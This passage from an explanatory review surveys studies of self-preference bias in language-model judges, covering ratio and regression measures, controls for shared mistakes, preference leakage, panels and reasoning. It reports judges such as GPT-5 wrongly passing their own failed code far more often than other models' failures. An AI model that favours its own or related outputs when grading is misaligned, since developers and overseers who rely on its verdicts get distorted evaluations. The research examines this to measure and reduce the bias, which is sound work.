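Later results suggest that predictability is only part of the explanation. Pombal and colleagues recalculated their ratio, in which 1 means no self-preference, for the quarter of outputs most predictable to each judge. It was 1.03 on HealthBench but 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, where it rose to 1.88 for outputs that the judge recognised as its own. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found a correlation of only −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference when judges compared answers in different languages.

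### How an unbiased judge can look biased

Wataoka and colleagues also measured self-preference directly against the human votes. They took pairs that included one of the judge's own answers and calculated

Bias = P(judge picks its own | people picked it) − P(judge picks the other | people picked the other)

A score of 0 means the judge agrees with people equally often whether they vote for or against its own answers. GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the votes for its own answers but only 42.5% of the votes against them, a score of 0.52. Of the other seven models, Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B also had clearly positive scores, and three had negative scores.

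The measure treats every human vote as correct, so it can show bias in an unbiased judge when one model is much stronger than its rivals. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 90 of 100 pairs, and voters pick the better answer 90% of the time. They would vote for GPT-4 in 82 pairs, 81 of them correctly, and against it in 18 pairs, 9 of them correctly. A perfect judge would agree with 81 of the 82 votes for GPT-4 (99%) but only 9 of the 18 votes against it (50%). The difference would give it a bias score of 0.49.

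GPT-4 may still have been biased, because the real error rate among voters is unknown. But people voted for GPT-4 in 88% of its pairs, so even a few mistaken votes could account for much of the 0.52. Tests with checkable answers, described in the next section, largely avoid this problem.

### Expert ratings and a statistical model

Trained raters should make fewer mistakes than anonymous voters. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answer 596 prompts, producing 5,364 outputs. Three trained people rated every output on six qualities, including completeness and factual correctness. The nine models then judged the same outputs with the same rubric.

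The researchers fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each factor contributes to a score. In simplified form, it is

judge's score = *α* + *β* × human score + *γ* × own output + *λ* × same family

"Own output" is 1 if the judge wrote the output and 0 otherwise, and "same family" is 1 if a related model wrote it and 0 otherwise. The coefficient *γ* is the bonus a judge gives its own output over an equally good one from an unrelated model. The full version also allows for differences in leniency between judges.

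GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own outputs higher than human ratings implied. Two older Claude models gave themselves almost no bonus, and Llama 3 8B scored its own outputs lower than human ratings implied. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges didn't. The bonuses were small, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but average scores were so close that this could change which of two leading models came first.

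The human ratings were still noisy. Krippendorff's alpha averaged only 0.28, although all three raters agreed 81% of the time. (Alpha is often low when nearly all outputs receive high scores.) Noise in the human scores makes the fitted *β* too small, so the regression corrects for only part of any real difference in quality. The rest ends up in *γ*:

estimated *γ* ≈ true *γ* + *β*(1 − *r*)*Δ*

Here *Δ* is how much better the judge's own outputs really are, and *r* is the share of the variation in human scores that reflects real quality. Suppose a judge has no bias, *β* is 1, *Δ* is 0.05, and *r* is 0.6. The regression would then give a bonus of 0.02, about the size of the effects in the study. For a judge whose outputs are worse than average, the error is negative and can hide a real bias.

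Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that human variability can inflate their estimates, so they replaced the human ratings with scores from a model family that had neither written nor judged the outputs. They found much the same pattern. Removing the two weakest models' outputs slightly reduced the bonuses, but those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained statistically significant. The evidence for a small bias in these two judges is therefore fairly good, though the exact size of the bias is uncertain.

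### Other models as the reference

Some researchers use a panel of models as the reference instead of people. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as a "gold judge". It measured self-preference as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives them. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama 3.1 70B. The panel gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so by that standard Qwen underrated them. Llama gave them only 50.0%, so comparing just the two models' ratings might suggest that Qwen was biased toward its own answers.

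The score was 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models have less self-preference, but small models' inability to judge could produce the same pattern. If a tiny model's answers deserve to win 5% of the time and the model picks winners at random, it will choose its own answers about 50% of the time and appear to have a bias of 45 points.

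The panel is also too imprecise to measure small differences reliably. In a check on 100 pairs, it agreed with people on 74, and the overall win rate it gave one model differed from theirs by three points. This three-point gap is larger than the 2.1 points measured for the 14-billion-parameter model.

In the study with the newest models, *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions from practising physicians. Each model then scored all eight answers to each question from 0 to 5 on five criteria and ranked them, without knowing which model had written which answer. The researchers measured rank bias by comparing the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave it. If a model ranked its own answer second and the others ranked it fourth on average, the rank bias is +2.

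The average was +1.22 places (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26), and all eight judges favoured their own answers. The table also shows how much higher each judge scored its own answers than the other judges did, and how often it ranked its own answer above a rival's.

| Judge | Rank bias (places) | Score bias (points out of 5) | Own answer ranked above a rival's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
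| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The three measures differ because they capture different things. The last column reflects answer quality as well as bias, so the Qwen models appear to favor themselves only a little because their answers were usually among the worst. The score bias depends on a judge's overall strictness, which may be why GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did while still ranking them near the top. Rank bias avoids both problems, but it has little room to show self-preference when the other judges already rank a model's answers highly. They put Claude Opus 5's answers about second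 on average, so its rank bias could hardly have exceeded one place.

Explicit criteria made little difference to the bias. When the models ranked responses to 100 questions without the rubric, their average bias was +1.26 places. The rubric's questions were broad, such as how useful a response was for clinical care, so the comparison doesn't test specific checks like the retailer's. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was smaller, between +0.53 and +0.62 places. Naming each response's author reduced the bias slightly.

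Comparing judges' verdicts on the same answer controls for answer quality, but it doesn't show which judge is right. GPT-5.6 Sol might include a detail that physicians value and then correctly reward it, while the other judges overlook it. Physicians had not finished their review when Ansari and colleagues published, so the study shows that models rank their own answers higher than other models do, but not that those rankings are wrong. *CyclicJudge* (2026) has the same limitation because it compares each judge with the average of its judges. On one benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored its own outputs 0.41 points above that average and every other model's outputs below it.

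### Families and similar models

If judges also favour models from their own family, choosing a different model from the same company won't remove the bias. The medical study found a family effect of +1.27 places, but that figure includes judges ranking their own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated family preference from self-preference by never letting a judge grade its own output. Judges from four families compared answers to 194 prompts in both orders, making 9,312 judgments.

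Awuni and colleagues measured family preference by comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others is more obvious but misleading. It exaggerates the preference of judges from the strongest family, because even fair judges will often choose that family's answers. In the table, support is the percentage of comparisons won, counting half for a pair where the verdict changed with the order of the answers. The last column shows the misleading measure, calculated from the published figures.

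| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from other judges | Difference (points) | Own judge's support for its family minus support for others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 | +8.4 | +5.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 | +7.6 | +16.0 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | +7.6 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 | +3.4 | +5.6 |

Qwen and Yi had the same family preference, but the misleading measure makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi almost neutral because their answers differed in quality. On 248 pairs where two human annotators agreed on a verdict, controlling for that verdict barely changed the family effect.

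Predictability also seems to matter. Judges gave tokens in their own family's text about twice the probability they gave tokens in other families' text. When Awuni and colleagues added token probability to their statistical model, the family effect fell by 61%. They treat this result as descriptive rather than as proof of cause.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no such preference. It compared judges' scores with human scores for the same answers and removed any effect shared by judges from other model families. The remaining differences for three families were between −0.035 and +0.028 standard deviations, well within what chance would produce. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) found relative self-preference in all twelve models that judged image captions, but mutual preference only within some families. They suspect that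 reused components and overlapping training data are responsible.

The preference can extend to models from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models give the same wrong answers to exam questions, after allowing for chance. Nine judges then marked free-text answers from other models as right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This may not involve favouritism, since a judge that gets a fact wrong will mark the same error as correct in any model's answer.

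### When a judge's outputs become training data

Companies often train one model on text written by another. A judge may then favour the student's answers because they resemble its own, which Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, call *preference leakage*. They describe three ways in which the judge can be related to the model that wrote the training data:

- **Same model.** One model writes the data and judges the student.
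- **Inheritance.** One of the two was built from the other, or learned from its outputs.
- **Same family.** The two are different versions or sizes from one series of models.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate student copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers, and the three original models then judged the students against one another. For each pair of judges, the leakage score averages the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the mean of the two judges' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the mean is 50%, and GPT-4o's excess is 10 points, or 20% of the mean.

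The table shows the results for Mistral students trained on data from the GPT and Gemini families.

| Relation between judge and data writer | Leakage score |
| --- | --- |
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, using the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, using different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, closely related versions | 8.9% |
| Same family, more distant versions | 2.8% |

Leakage also appeared between Llama and Gemini (16.4%), but not between GPT-4o and Llama (−0.1%). The score measures only disagreement between two judges, so it would miss a preference that both shared. Li and colleagues separately compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones on pairs that included an answer from a model trained on GPT data. The rate at which GPT-4 wrongly preferred the related model's answer was 17.8 points higher than the rate at which it wrongly rejected it.

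Recognition doesn't explain this well, because the judges did little better than chance, and sometimes worse, when asked to identify their students' answers. Yet a small classifier correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the training had left detectable traces of style or format.

A prompt-improving loop doesn't change the target model's weights, but the optimiser may add examples written by the judge to the prompt. Li and colleagues tested a similar setup by giving the student four of a model's answers as examples instead of training it on them. The leakage score was −2.7%, which gives no sign that the examples alone made the judge favour the student's outputs. They tested only one pair of data writers, GPT-4o and Gemini, and an optimiser that rewrites a prompt many times to raise its score from the same judge could have a stronger effect.

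## Self-preference measured where answers can be checked

Mistakes by human voters or panels of models can make a fair judge look biased. Researchers can avoid most of this error by testing judges on maths problems, exam questions and programming tasks, where they can check which output is right using an answer key or code. The main studies of this kind report different quantities, and much of the apparent conflict between them disappears when their results are put on the same scale.

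### Legitimate and harmful self-preference

A model that picks its own answer may be right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025; a different team from that of *Beyond the Surface*) tested how often this is the case, using eleven models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. The models answered 500 competition maths problems from MATH500, 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, and short programming tasks from MBPP+. Each model then compared its own answers with those of seven other models, from the tiny Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. The judge wasn't told which model had written which answer, saw each pair in both orders, and could declare a tie.

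The analysis uses only pairs in which exactly one answer is correct. Chen and colleagues call a judge's choice of its own answer *legitimate* if that answer is correct and *harmful* if the rival's is. Within these pairs, they measured

legitimate share = P(own answer is correct | judge picks its own)

harmful rate = P(judge picks its own | rival's answer is correct)

Most of the strong models' self-preference was legitimate. Models that solved more tasks also judged more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90, and they picked their own answers more often. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own MATH500 answer, that answer was the correct one about 97% of the time.

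When Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and its rival was right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time on MATH500. This harmful rate was 73.5% on MMLU and 63% on MBPP+. Better models tended to have higher harmful rates on maths and exam questions, but the relationship was weaker on code.

The 97% and the 86% are compatible. Suppose a judge's own answer is the correct one in 95 of 100 such pairs. If the judge always picks its own answer without reading anything, its legitimate share is 95% and its harmful rate is 100%. The legitimate share therefore depends heavily on how good the model is at the task, so a high share doesn't show that the model can judge.

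The 86% is also less reliable than it looks, because it gives equal weight to each of the seven rivals. The results were 100% for five of them, 53% for GPT-4o and 50% for Mistral Small. Weak rivals rarely solve a problem that Qwen2.5-72B gets wrong, so the five 100% results are probably based on only a few problems each. Counting every problem equally would probably give a lower figure.

The judge's instructions may have contributed too. For maths and exam questions, the judge was asked which answer was of better quality, with no mention of correctness. A small model can guess the right option and explain it badly, so a judge asked only about quality could reasonably prefer a well-argued wrong answer. This fits the MMLU results, where Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer every time against Llama 3.2 1B but only 21% of the time against GPT-4o. For code, however, the judge was asked which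 function was more accurate, and its harmful rate was still 63%, so a vague criterion can't explain the whole effect.

### Would another model's wrong answer win too?

A judge that gets a problem wrong may accept the same mistake from any author. The harmful rate includes these cases as self-preference, even though authorship doesn't affect the judgment.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took questions that the judge had got wrong and a rival had got right, and recorded the probability that the judge would vote for its own answer. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, kept the rival's answer, and asked again. For each question *x*, they calculated

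*Δs*(*x*) = *s*(*x*, *oⱼ*, *oᵣ*) − *s*(*x*, *oₖ*, *oᵣ*)

Here *oⱼ* is the judge's own wrong answer, *oₖ* is the substitute and *oᵣ* is the rival's right answer. The function *s* is the probability of a vote against the rival, averaged over both orders of the answers. If several other models had also failed the question, Roytburg and colleagues averaged over those models' answers. The mean of *Δs* is the excess support a judge gives to its own mistakes. If a judge votes for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 60% and for other models' wrong answers with an average probability of 50%, its excess is 10 percentage points, although its uncontrolled rate is 60%.

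Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier experiments with this control, covering 37,448 evaluation pairs. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference also appeared when the judge was looking at someone else's mistake, which leaves 10.4% specific to its own. In 44% of the experiments the excess was zero or negative, and half of the results lost statistical significance. (The paper's abstract attaches the 89.6% to something else, but its introduction and conclusion both support this reading.)

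The table shows how much individual judges differed. The middle column follows from the other two.

| Judge and test | Support for its own wrong answer | Support for another model's wrong answer | Excess (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MBPP+ | 25.8% | 15.5% | +10.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
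| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH500 | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| GPT-4, XSUM summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

The 10.4% is an average of positive and negative results that partly cancel out, so it doesn't mean that every judge has a small bias. Qwen2.5-72B kept more than a third of its effect on MATH500 (20.0 of 54.1 points), although it had only 20 wrong answers there. The larger Qwen models generally kept more than the smaller ones. GPT-4, by contrast, supported its own inferior summaries much less than those of other models. That result comes from a rerun of the summarisation study that first linked self-recognition to self-preference. It is less certain than the others because GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior.

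The control is fair only if the substitute is about as bad as the answer it replaces. Judges with high overall win rates tended to get substitutes from models with high win rates (correlation 0.85), and excluding substitutes from the judge's own family changed little. Roytburg and colleagues also tried a stricter version, in which the substitute had to reach the same wrong final answer. Across the maths, exam and code tests, this lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average excess from 12.8 to 7.9 points but raised Llama 3.3 70B's from 4.4 to 13.5, so the figure for any one judge is less reliable than the general finding.

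When a judge prefers a wrong answer to a right one, a prompt-improving loop would reward the prompt that produced the wrong answer, whether or not authorship influenced the judge. The remedy, however, depends on the cause. Hiding authorship can't help a judge that is unable to identify the right answer. An answer key would help, and a judge that is better at the task might.

### Yes/no checks with known answers

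In both studies, the judge had to choose between two answers. Pombal and colleagues instead asked judges to grade one output at a time against yes/no checks, which might reduce bias. Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote outputs and graded all of them, including their own.

For two of the benchmarks, code determined the correct verdict. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. Pombal and colleagues also took 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests from LiveCodeBench. The judge had to say whether a program would pass each test, and running the program showed whether it did.

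For judge *J* and the outputs of model *G*, the wrong-pass rate is

*O*(*J*, *G*) = failed checks that *J* marks as passed / all checks that *G*'s outputs failed

The self-preference ratio introduced earlier is then

ratio = *O*(*J*, *J*) / average of *O*(*J*, *G*) over unrelated models *G*

If a judge wrongly passes 12% of the checks that its own outputs failed and 8% of those that other models' outputs failed, the ratio is 1.5 and the gap is 4 percentage points. If the rates are 2% and 0.1%, the ratio is 20 but the gap is only 1.9 percentage points. The ratio can be high even when the judge makes very few mistakes, so the two rates need to be reported with it.

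The table gives both rates for four judges, with the ratio in brackets.

| Judge | IFEval: own, others | LiveCodeBench: own, others | HealthBench: own, others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 21.9%, 14.9% (1.47) | 38.0%, 1.9% (20.15) | 8.3%, 5.4% (1.54) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.9%, 36.6% (0.98) | 29.7%, 16.6% (1.78) | 3.1%, 3.3% (0.93) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 80.0%, 61.7% (1.30) | 6.3%, 7.6% (0.83) | 10.2%, 9.1% (1.12) |
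| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.1%, 70.6% (1.12) | 77.8%, 57.9% (1.34) | 17.0%, 24.1% (0.71) |

On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but the evidence was clear for only two judges. GPT-5's outputs failed only 32 checks, and it wrongly passed seven of them, so its ratio of 1.47 could easily be chance. A more serious problem was that most judges missed most failures, whichever model had written the output. Llama 4 Maverick wrongly passed about 71% of the checks that unrelated models' outputs failed, and many of these failures can be found with a few lines of code. If the retailer asked such a judge to enforce the 40-word limit, general inaccuracy would do more harm than favouritism.

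Most judges favoured themselves on LiveCodeBench. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38.0% of its own failed tests and 1.9% of other models', so its ratio of 20 reflects a large gap as well as a small denominator. Pombal and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the ratio, 16.6 to 24.6, is probably too narrow because they treated each failed test as independent evidence. A single faulty program can fail many tests for the same reason, and with about 32 tests per problem, GPT-5's 337 failures may come from only a few dozen programs.

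The HealthBench results are less certain because no program can decide whether medical advice meets a criterion. Pombal and colleagues instead used a majority vote of five judges from different families. By that standard, GPT-5 favoured its own outputs, while Llama 4 Maverick judged its own more harshly than others'. After allowing for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave its own outputs a bonus of 4.6 points out of 100, which could change the ranking of leading models. The panel included GPT-oss-120B, which is from the same family as GPT-5. With that family left out of the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

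On HealthBench, self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals, although the estimate for communication is very imprecise. It was slightly stronger for criteria that a good output should fail because they describe a fault. The retailer can avoid such criteria by having each check describe what a good summary does.

### Are a strong model's mistakes harder to spot?

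GPT-5 rarely fails a programming test, and its failures may be subtler than those of a weak model, so a judge could pass more of them without favouring GPT-5. To control for this, Pombal and colleagues sorted the programs by how hard they were to grade, measured by how many mistakes all twelve judges made on them.

Strong models' failures were harder to grade. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests came from programs that the judges graded with less than 70% accuracy, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B. The next table gives the ratios for programs of similar difficulty.

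| Average accuracy of the twelve judges | GPT-5 | GPT-oss-120B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50–60% (hardest) | 13.7 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 60–70% | 14.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 70–80% | 7.4 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| 80–90% (easiest) | 0.0 | 7.4 | 2.8 |

Difficulty explains part of GPT-5's ratio, which falls below 20 in every row, but a large bias remains in the first three rows. GPT-oss-120B shows no clear bias in the two hardest groups, since both confidence intervals include 1.

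A stricter comparison used only tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. GPT-5 was still 7.1 times as likely to pass its own program as GPT-oss-120B's, 5.5 times as likely as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 12.3 times as likely as Qwen 3 235B's. Each comparison used 209 to 247 tests.

Even so, two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. Suppose GPT-5 misreads a problem and writes a program based on that misreading. When it grades the program, it may misread the problem the same way and pass it. Another model may have read the problem correctly but made an error in a loop, which GPT-5 can find. GPT-5 would then have a high ratio without favouring its own work because it is its own. Goel and colleagues found that judges give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble theirs, and the model whose mistakes most resemble GPT-5's is GPT-5 itself.

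The results for models from the same family support the same conclusion. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-oss-120B was 6.0 times as likely to pass its own failed solutions as those of unrelated models, but 9.0 times as likely to pass those of GPT-5, which is in its family. A judge that recognised and favoured its own work should pass its own failures more often than GPT-5's. The result would be better explained by mistakes the two models share, or by GPT-5's failures being harder to spot.

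### What the judge recognises, and how much it has to read

Self-recognition is still somewhat connected with the bias. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 when judges recognised their own outputs and 0.72 when they didn't. The difference was smaller on HealthBench (1.01 and 0.78) and within the margin of error on IFEval (1.16 and 1.09). These figures can't establish that recognition causes the preference, because a judge might both attribute a program to itself and pass it because the program looks right.

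On LiveCodeBench, the bias was more closely related to output length than to predictability. The ratio was 0.9 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own outputs and 5.3 for the longest. On HealthBench it rose only from 0.96 to 1.10, and on IFEval it showed no steady pattern. Long programs take more work to check, so length may partly be another measure of difficulty.

### Judging formats and panels

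Pombal and colleagues also compared judging formats on IFEval, leaving out GPT-5 and the Claude models because of the cost. Self-preference was clearly worst in pairwise comparisons, and was lower and similar in direct scoring and yes/no checks. One possible reason is that a pairwise comparison puts the judge's own output next to a competitor's, which makes it easier for the judge to recognize its own.

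An authorship bonus cancels out when the same target model wrote both summaries, so it matters to the retailer mainly when choosing which company's model to use.

With yes/no checks, giving the judge one check at a time led to slightly more self-preference than giving it the whole list. Huynh and colleagues found that giving checks separately brought judges closer to human graders, so reducing self-preference can conflict with improving agreement with humans. The difference in self-preference was small, so the choice should probably be based on accuracy.

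A panel can dilute one judge's bias. Pombal and colleagues formed a panel from the largest judge in each of five families and took the majority verdict. They compared each member's self-preference ratio with the panel's ratio for that member's outputs.

| Member | IFEval: alone, panel | LiveCodeBench: alone, panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 1.47, 1.10 | 20.15, 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98, 0.99 | 1.78, 1.29 |
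| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30, 1.19 | 0.83, 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12, 0.97 | 1.34, 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08, 1.08 | 1.03, 0.41 |

On LiveCodeBench, the panel significantly lowered four of the five ratios, but it was still about four times as likely to pass GPT-5's failures as those of unrelated models. On IFEval, no individual change was significant. The panel was at least as accurate as its members, which is a good reason to use one even where it does little to reduce bias.

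Majority voting can't remove mistakes that most judges share. To measure these, Pombal and colleagues looked at checks that every model's output had failed. The correct verdict is always "failed", so any agreement beyond chance must come from judges passing the same failures. This agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.31 on IFEval, which had only 60 such verdicts, and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench. GPT-5's programs may also contain errors that are hard for any judge to find, which would keep the panel's ratio high without any bias towards GPT-5.

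Pombal and colleagues conclude that accurate members matter most for reducing bias and that a variety of families matters less, but their analysis doesn't establish this. It examines the average of the members' own ratios, not the result when they vote together, and that average was higher in panels with more accurate members. They have better evidence for their suggestion to remove checks on which judges often disagree, which lowered self-preference on IFEval. For the retailer, rewriting such a check with the clerks would be better than deleting it, since the check may matter.

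### Putting the results on one scale

Roytburg and colleagues report how much of a judge's effect is specific to its own outputs, while Pombal and colleagues report a ratio. One converts into the other:

self-specific share = 1 − 1/ratio

If a judge wrongly passes 12% of its own failures and 8% of other models', its ratio is 1.5, and the excess over 8% makes up a third of the wrong passes it gives itself. Roytburg and colleagues found an average share of 10.4%, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.12. The twelve ratios on IFEval average about 1.14, a share of roughly 12%. The two averages are therefore close, although one study emphasises that most of the effect disappears and the other that some of it persists.

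Some individual results are also close. Qwen2.5-72B's excess on MATH500 corresponds to a ratio of 1.6, and GPT-5's ratio on HealthBench was 1.5. GPT-5 on LiveCodeBench is the clear outlier, with a share of 95%.

The conversion is only approximate, because the studies also differ in design. Chen and colleagues and Roytburg and colleagues mostly tested models released in 2024, while Pombal and colleagues used models from 2025. All the results with GPT-5 as a judge come from yes/no checks, so the format changed along with the age of the models. Roytburg and colleagues matched each wrong answer with another wrong answer to the same question, whereas the main ratio from Pombal and colleagues pools every failed check, so the judge's own failures can come from different problems than the other models' failures. Their difficulty groups and shared-failure tests partly correct for this and lower GPT-5's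 ratio without removing the bias.

The results support a modest average bias, with large differences between judges and tasks. They also suggest that stronger judges are more biased. It is unclear whether a strong model favours its own mistakes because they are its own or because it repeats the reasoning that produced them.

### Does reasoning before the verdict help?

Developers often ask a judge to reason before it gives a verdict, and Chen and colleagues tested whether this reduces harmful self-preference. Five judges first gave a verdict with no reasoning and then with a short explanation, typically 100 to 400 tokens long. The third condition used related models that were trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and wrote longer traces. The table averages the harmful self-preference rates over the five judges.

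| Reasoning before the verdict | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 66% | 52% |
| Short | 29% | 54% | 32% |
| Long | 22% | 49% | 11% |

The fall from no reasoning to short reasoning is good evidence, because the same models judged the same answers. The further fall with long reasoning is harder to interpret, because those judges were different models grading their own answers, so the set of mistakes was different too.

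Other results seem to conflict with this. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues compared two reasoning models with an ordinary one, using a panel of models as the reference. Both reasoning models still favoured themselves, though not necessarily less than the ordinary model did. Pombal and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of two judges on IFEval. GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 at low effort and 1.60 at high, with wide margins of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 0.98 at its default setting and between 1.55 and 1.63 at the three effort levels they specified, while its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%.

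A ratio can rise even when a judge makes fewer mistakes of every kind. Suppose reasoning cuts a judge's wrong passes from 30% to 12% on its own outputs and from 20% to 6% on other models'. The gap between the two rates shrinks from 10 points to 6, but the ratio rises from 1.5 to 2. Something like this may have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Pombal and colleagues don't give the separate rates at each level of effort, so this explanation is a guess.

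The control used by Roytburg and colleagues addresses this more directly, and they found only limited evidence that reasoning helps. Their tables are somewhat more favourable to reasoning than that summary. The excess was lower with reasoning in 11 of 15 combinations of judge and test. On MMLU it fell for all five judges, although four of them supported their own wrong answers more often than before, because their support for other models' wrong answers rose by more. On MATH500 the excess rose for three of the five. The results with and without reasoning also come from samples of very different sizes (66 and 765 wrong answers for Qwen2.5-32B on MMLU), so a change may partly reflect different questions.

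*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that a judge in thinking mode was more robust to every bias the paper tested, including preferences for longer answers and for whichever answer came first, but the paper didn't test self-preference. The retailer has good reason to let its judge think first, since a more accurate judge misses fewer bad summaries. But thinking may not make the judge fair when it compares a model from its own developer with a competitor's.

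### An experiment that could settle the question

The missing experiment would take two models that misread a problem in the same way and reach the same wrong answer, then have each model grade both answers. If shared reasoning causes the bias, each model should pass the other's answer about as often as its own. If authorship or familiar style matters, each should pass its own answer more often. The stricter control in Roytburg and colleagues' study came close to this by matching final answers, but two models can reach the same wrong answer through different reasoning.

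The same judges would have to do this in pairwise comparisons and yes/no checks, with and without reasoning. Publishing both wrong-pass rates would let readers calculate the gap and the ratio. Confidence intervals should group all the checks on the same program or question.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of responses built to be of equal quality, so any consistent preference, in either direction, counts as bias. The result depends on whether the two responses really are equal, which is easier to establish for a maths answer than for a summary.

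Collecting enough mistakes is difficult in practice. A simple comparison needs about 880 failed checks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between wrong-pass rates of 12% and 8%. A model that fails 5% of its checks would have to attempt about 17,600 to produce that many. Matching the mistakes would make each comparison more informative but would discard most of the mistakes. The strongest judges, which developers most want to use, are therefore the hardest to test.

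## Experiments that change authorship cues or the judging procedure

Researchers can keep an output the same and change only the information the judge gets about its author, instead of matching one model's mistakes with another's. If the score changes, the quality of the output can't be the reason. Other experiments change the wording of the output, the number of judges or the grading method, and measure whether the bias shrinks.

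### Judging choices instead of writing

A judge might recognise its own phrasing in an unlabelled text. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed that possibility by having models choose sentences instead of writing them. Ten models received the same list of 200 one-sentence story constraints, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model picked the 20 constraints it considered most useful for a single story, and did this 30 times. The selections still differed enough between models that a simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

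In the first experiment, the same ten models scored all 300 selections without knowing their source. They gave 1 to 7 points for originality, coherence, "dimensionality" (how much the constraints depend on one another) and "tellability" (whether the story is worth telling). Seven of them scored their own selections higher on average than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best.

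To separate favouritism from quality, Chae and colleagues fitted the model

score = *β*₀ + *βₛ* × own selection + judge + selector + selection

"Own selection" is 1 if the judge made the selection and 0 otherwise. The last three terms adjust for the judge's strictness, the general quality of the selecting model's choices, and the quality of the particular selection. The coefficient *βₛ* is the bonus that judges give their own selections. With all ten judges, it was 0.18 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.23). After the researchers excluded two judges, it was 0.003 (−0.05 to 0.06).

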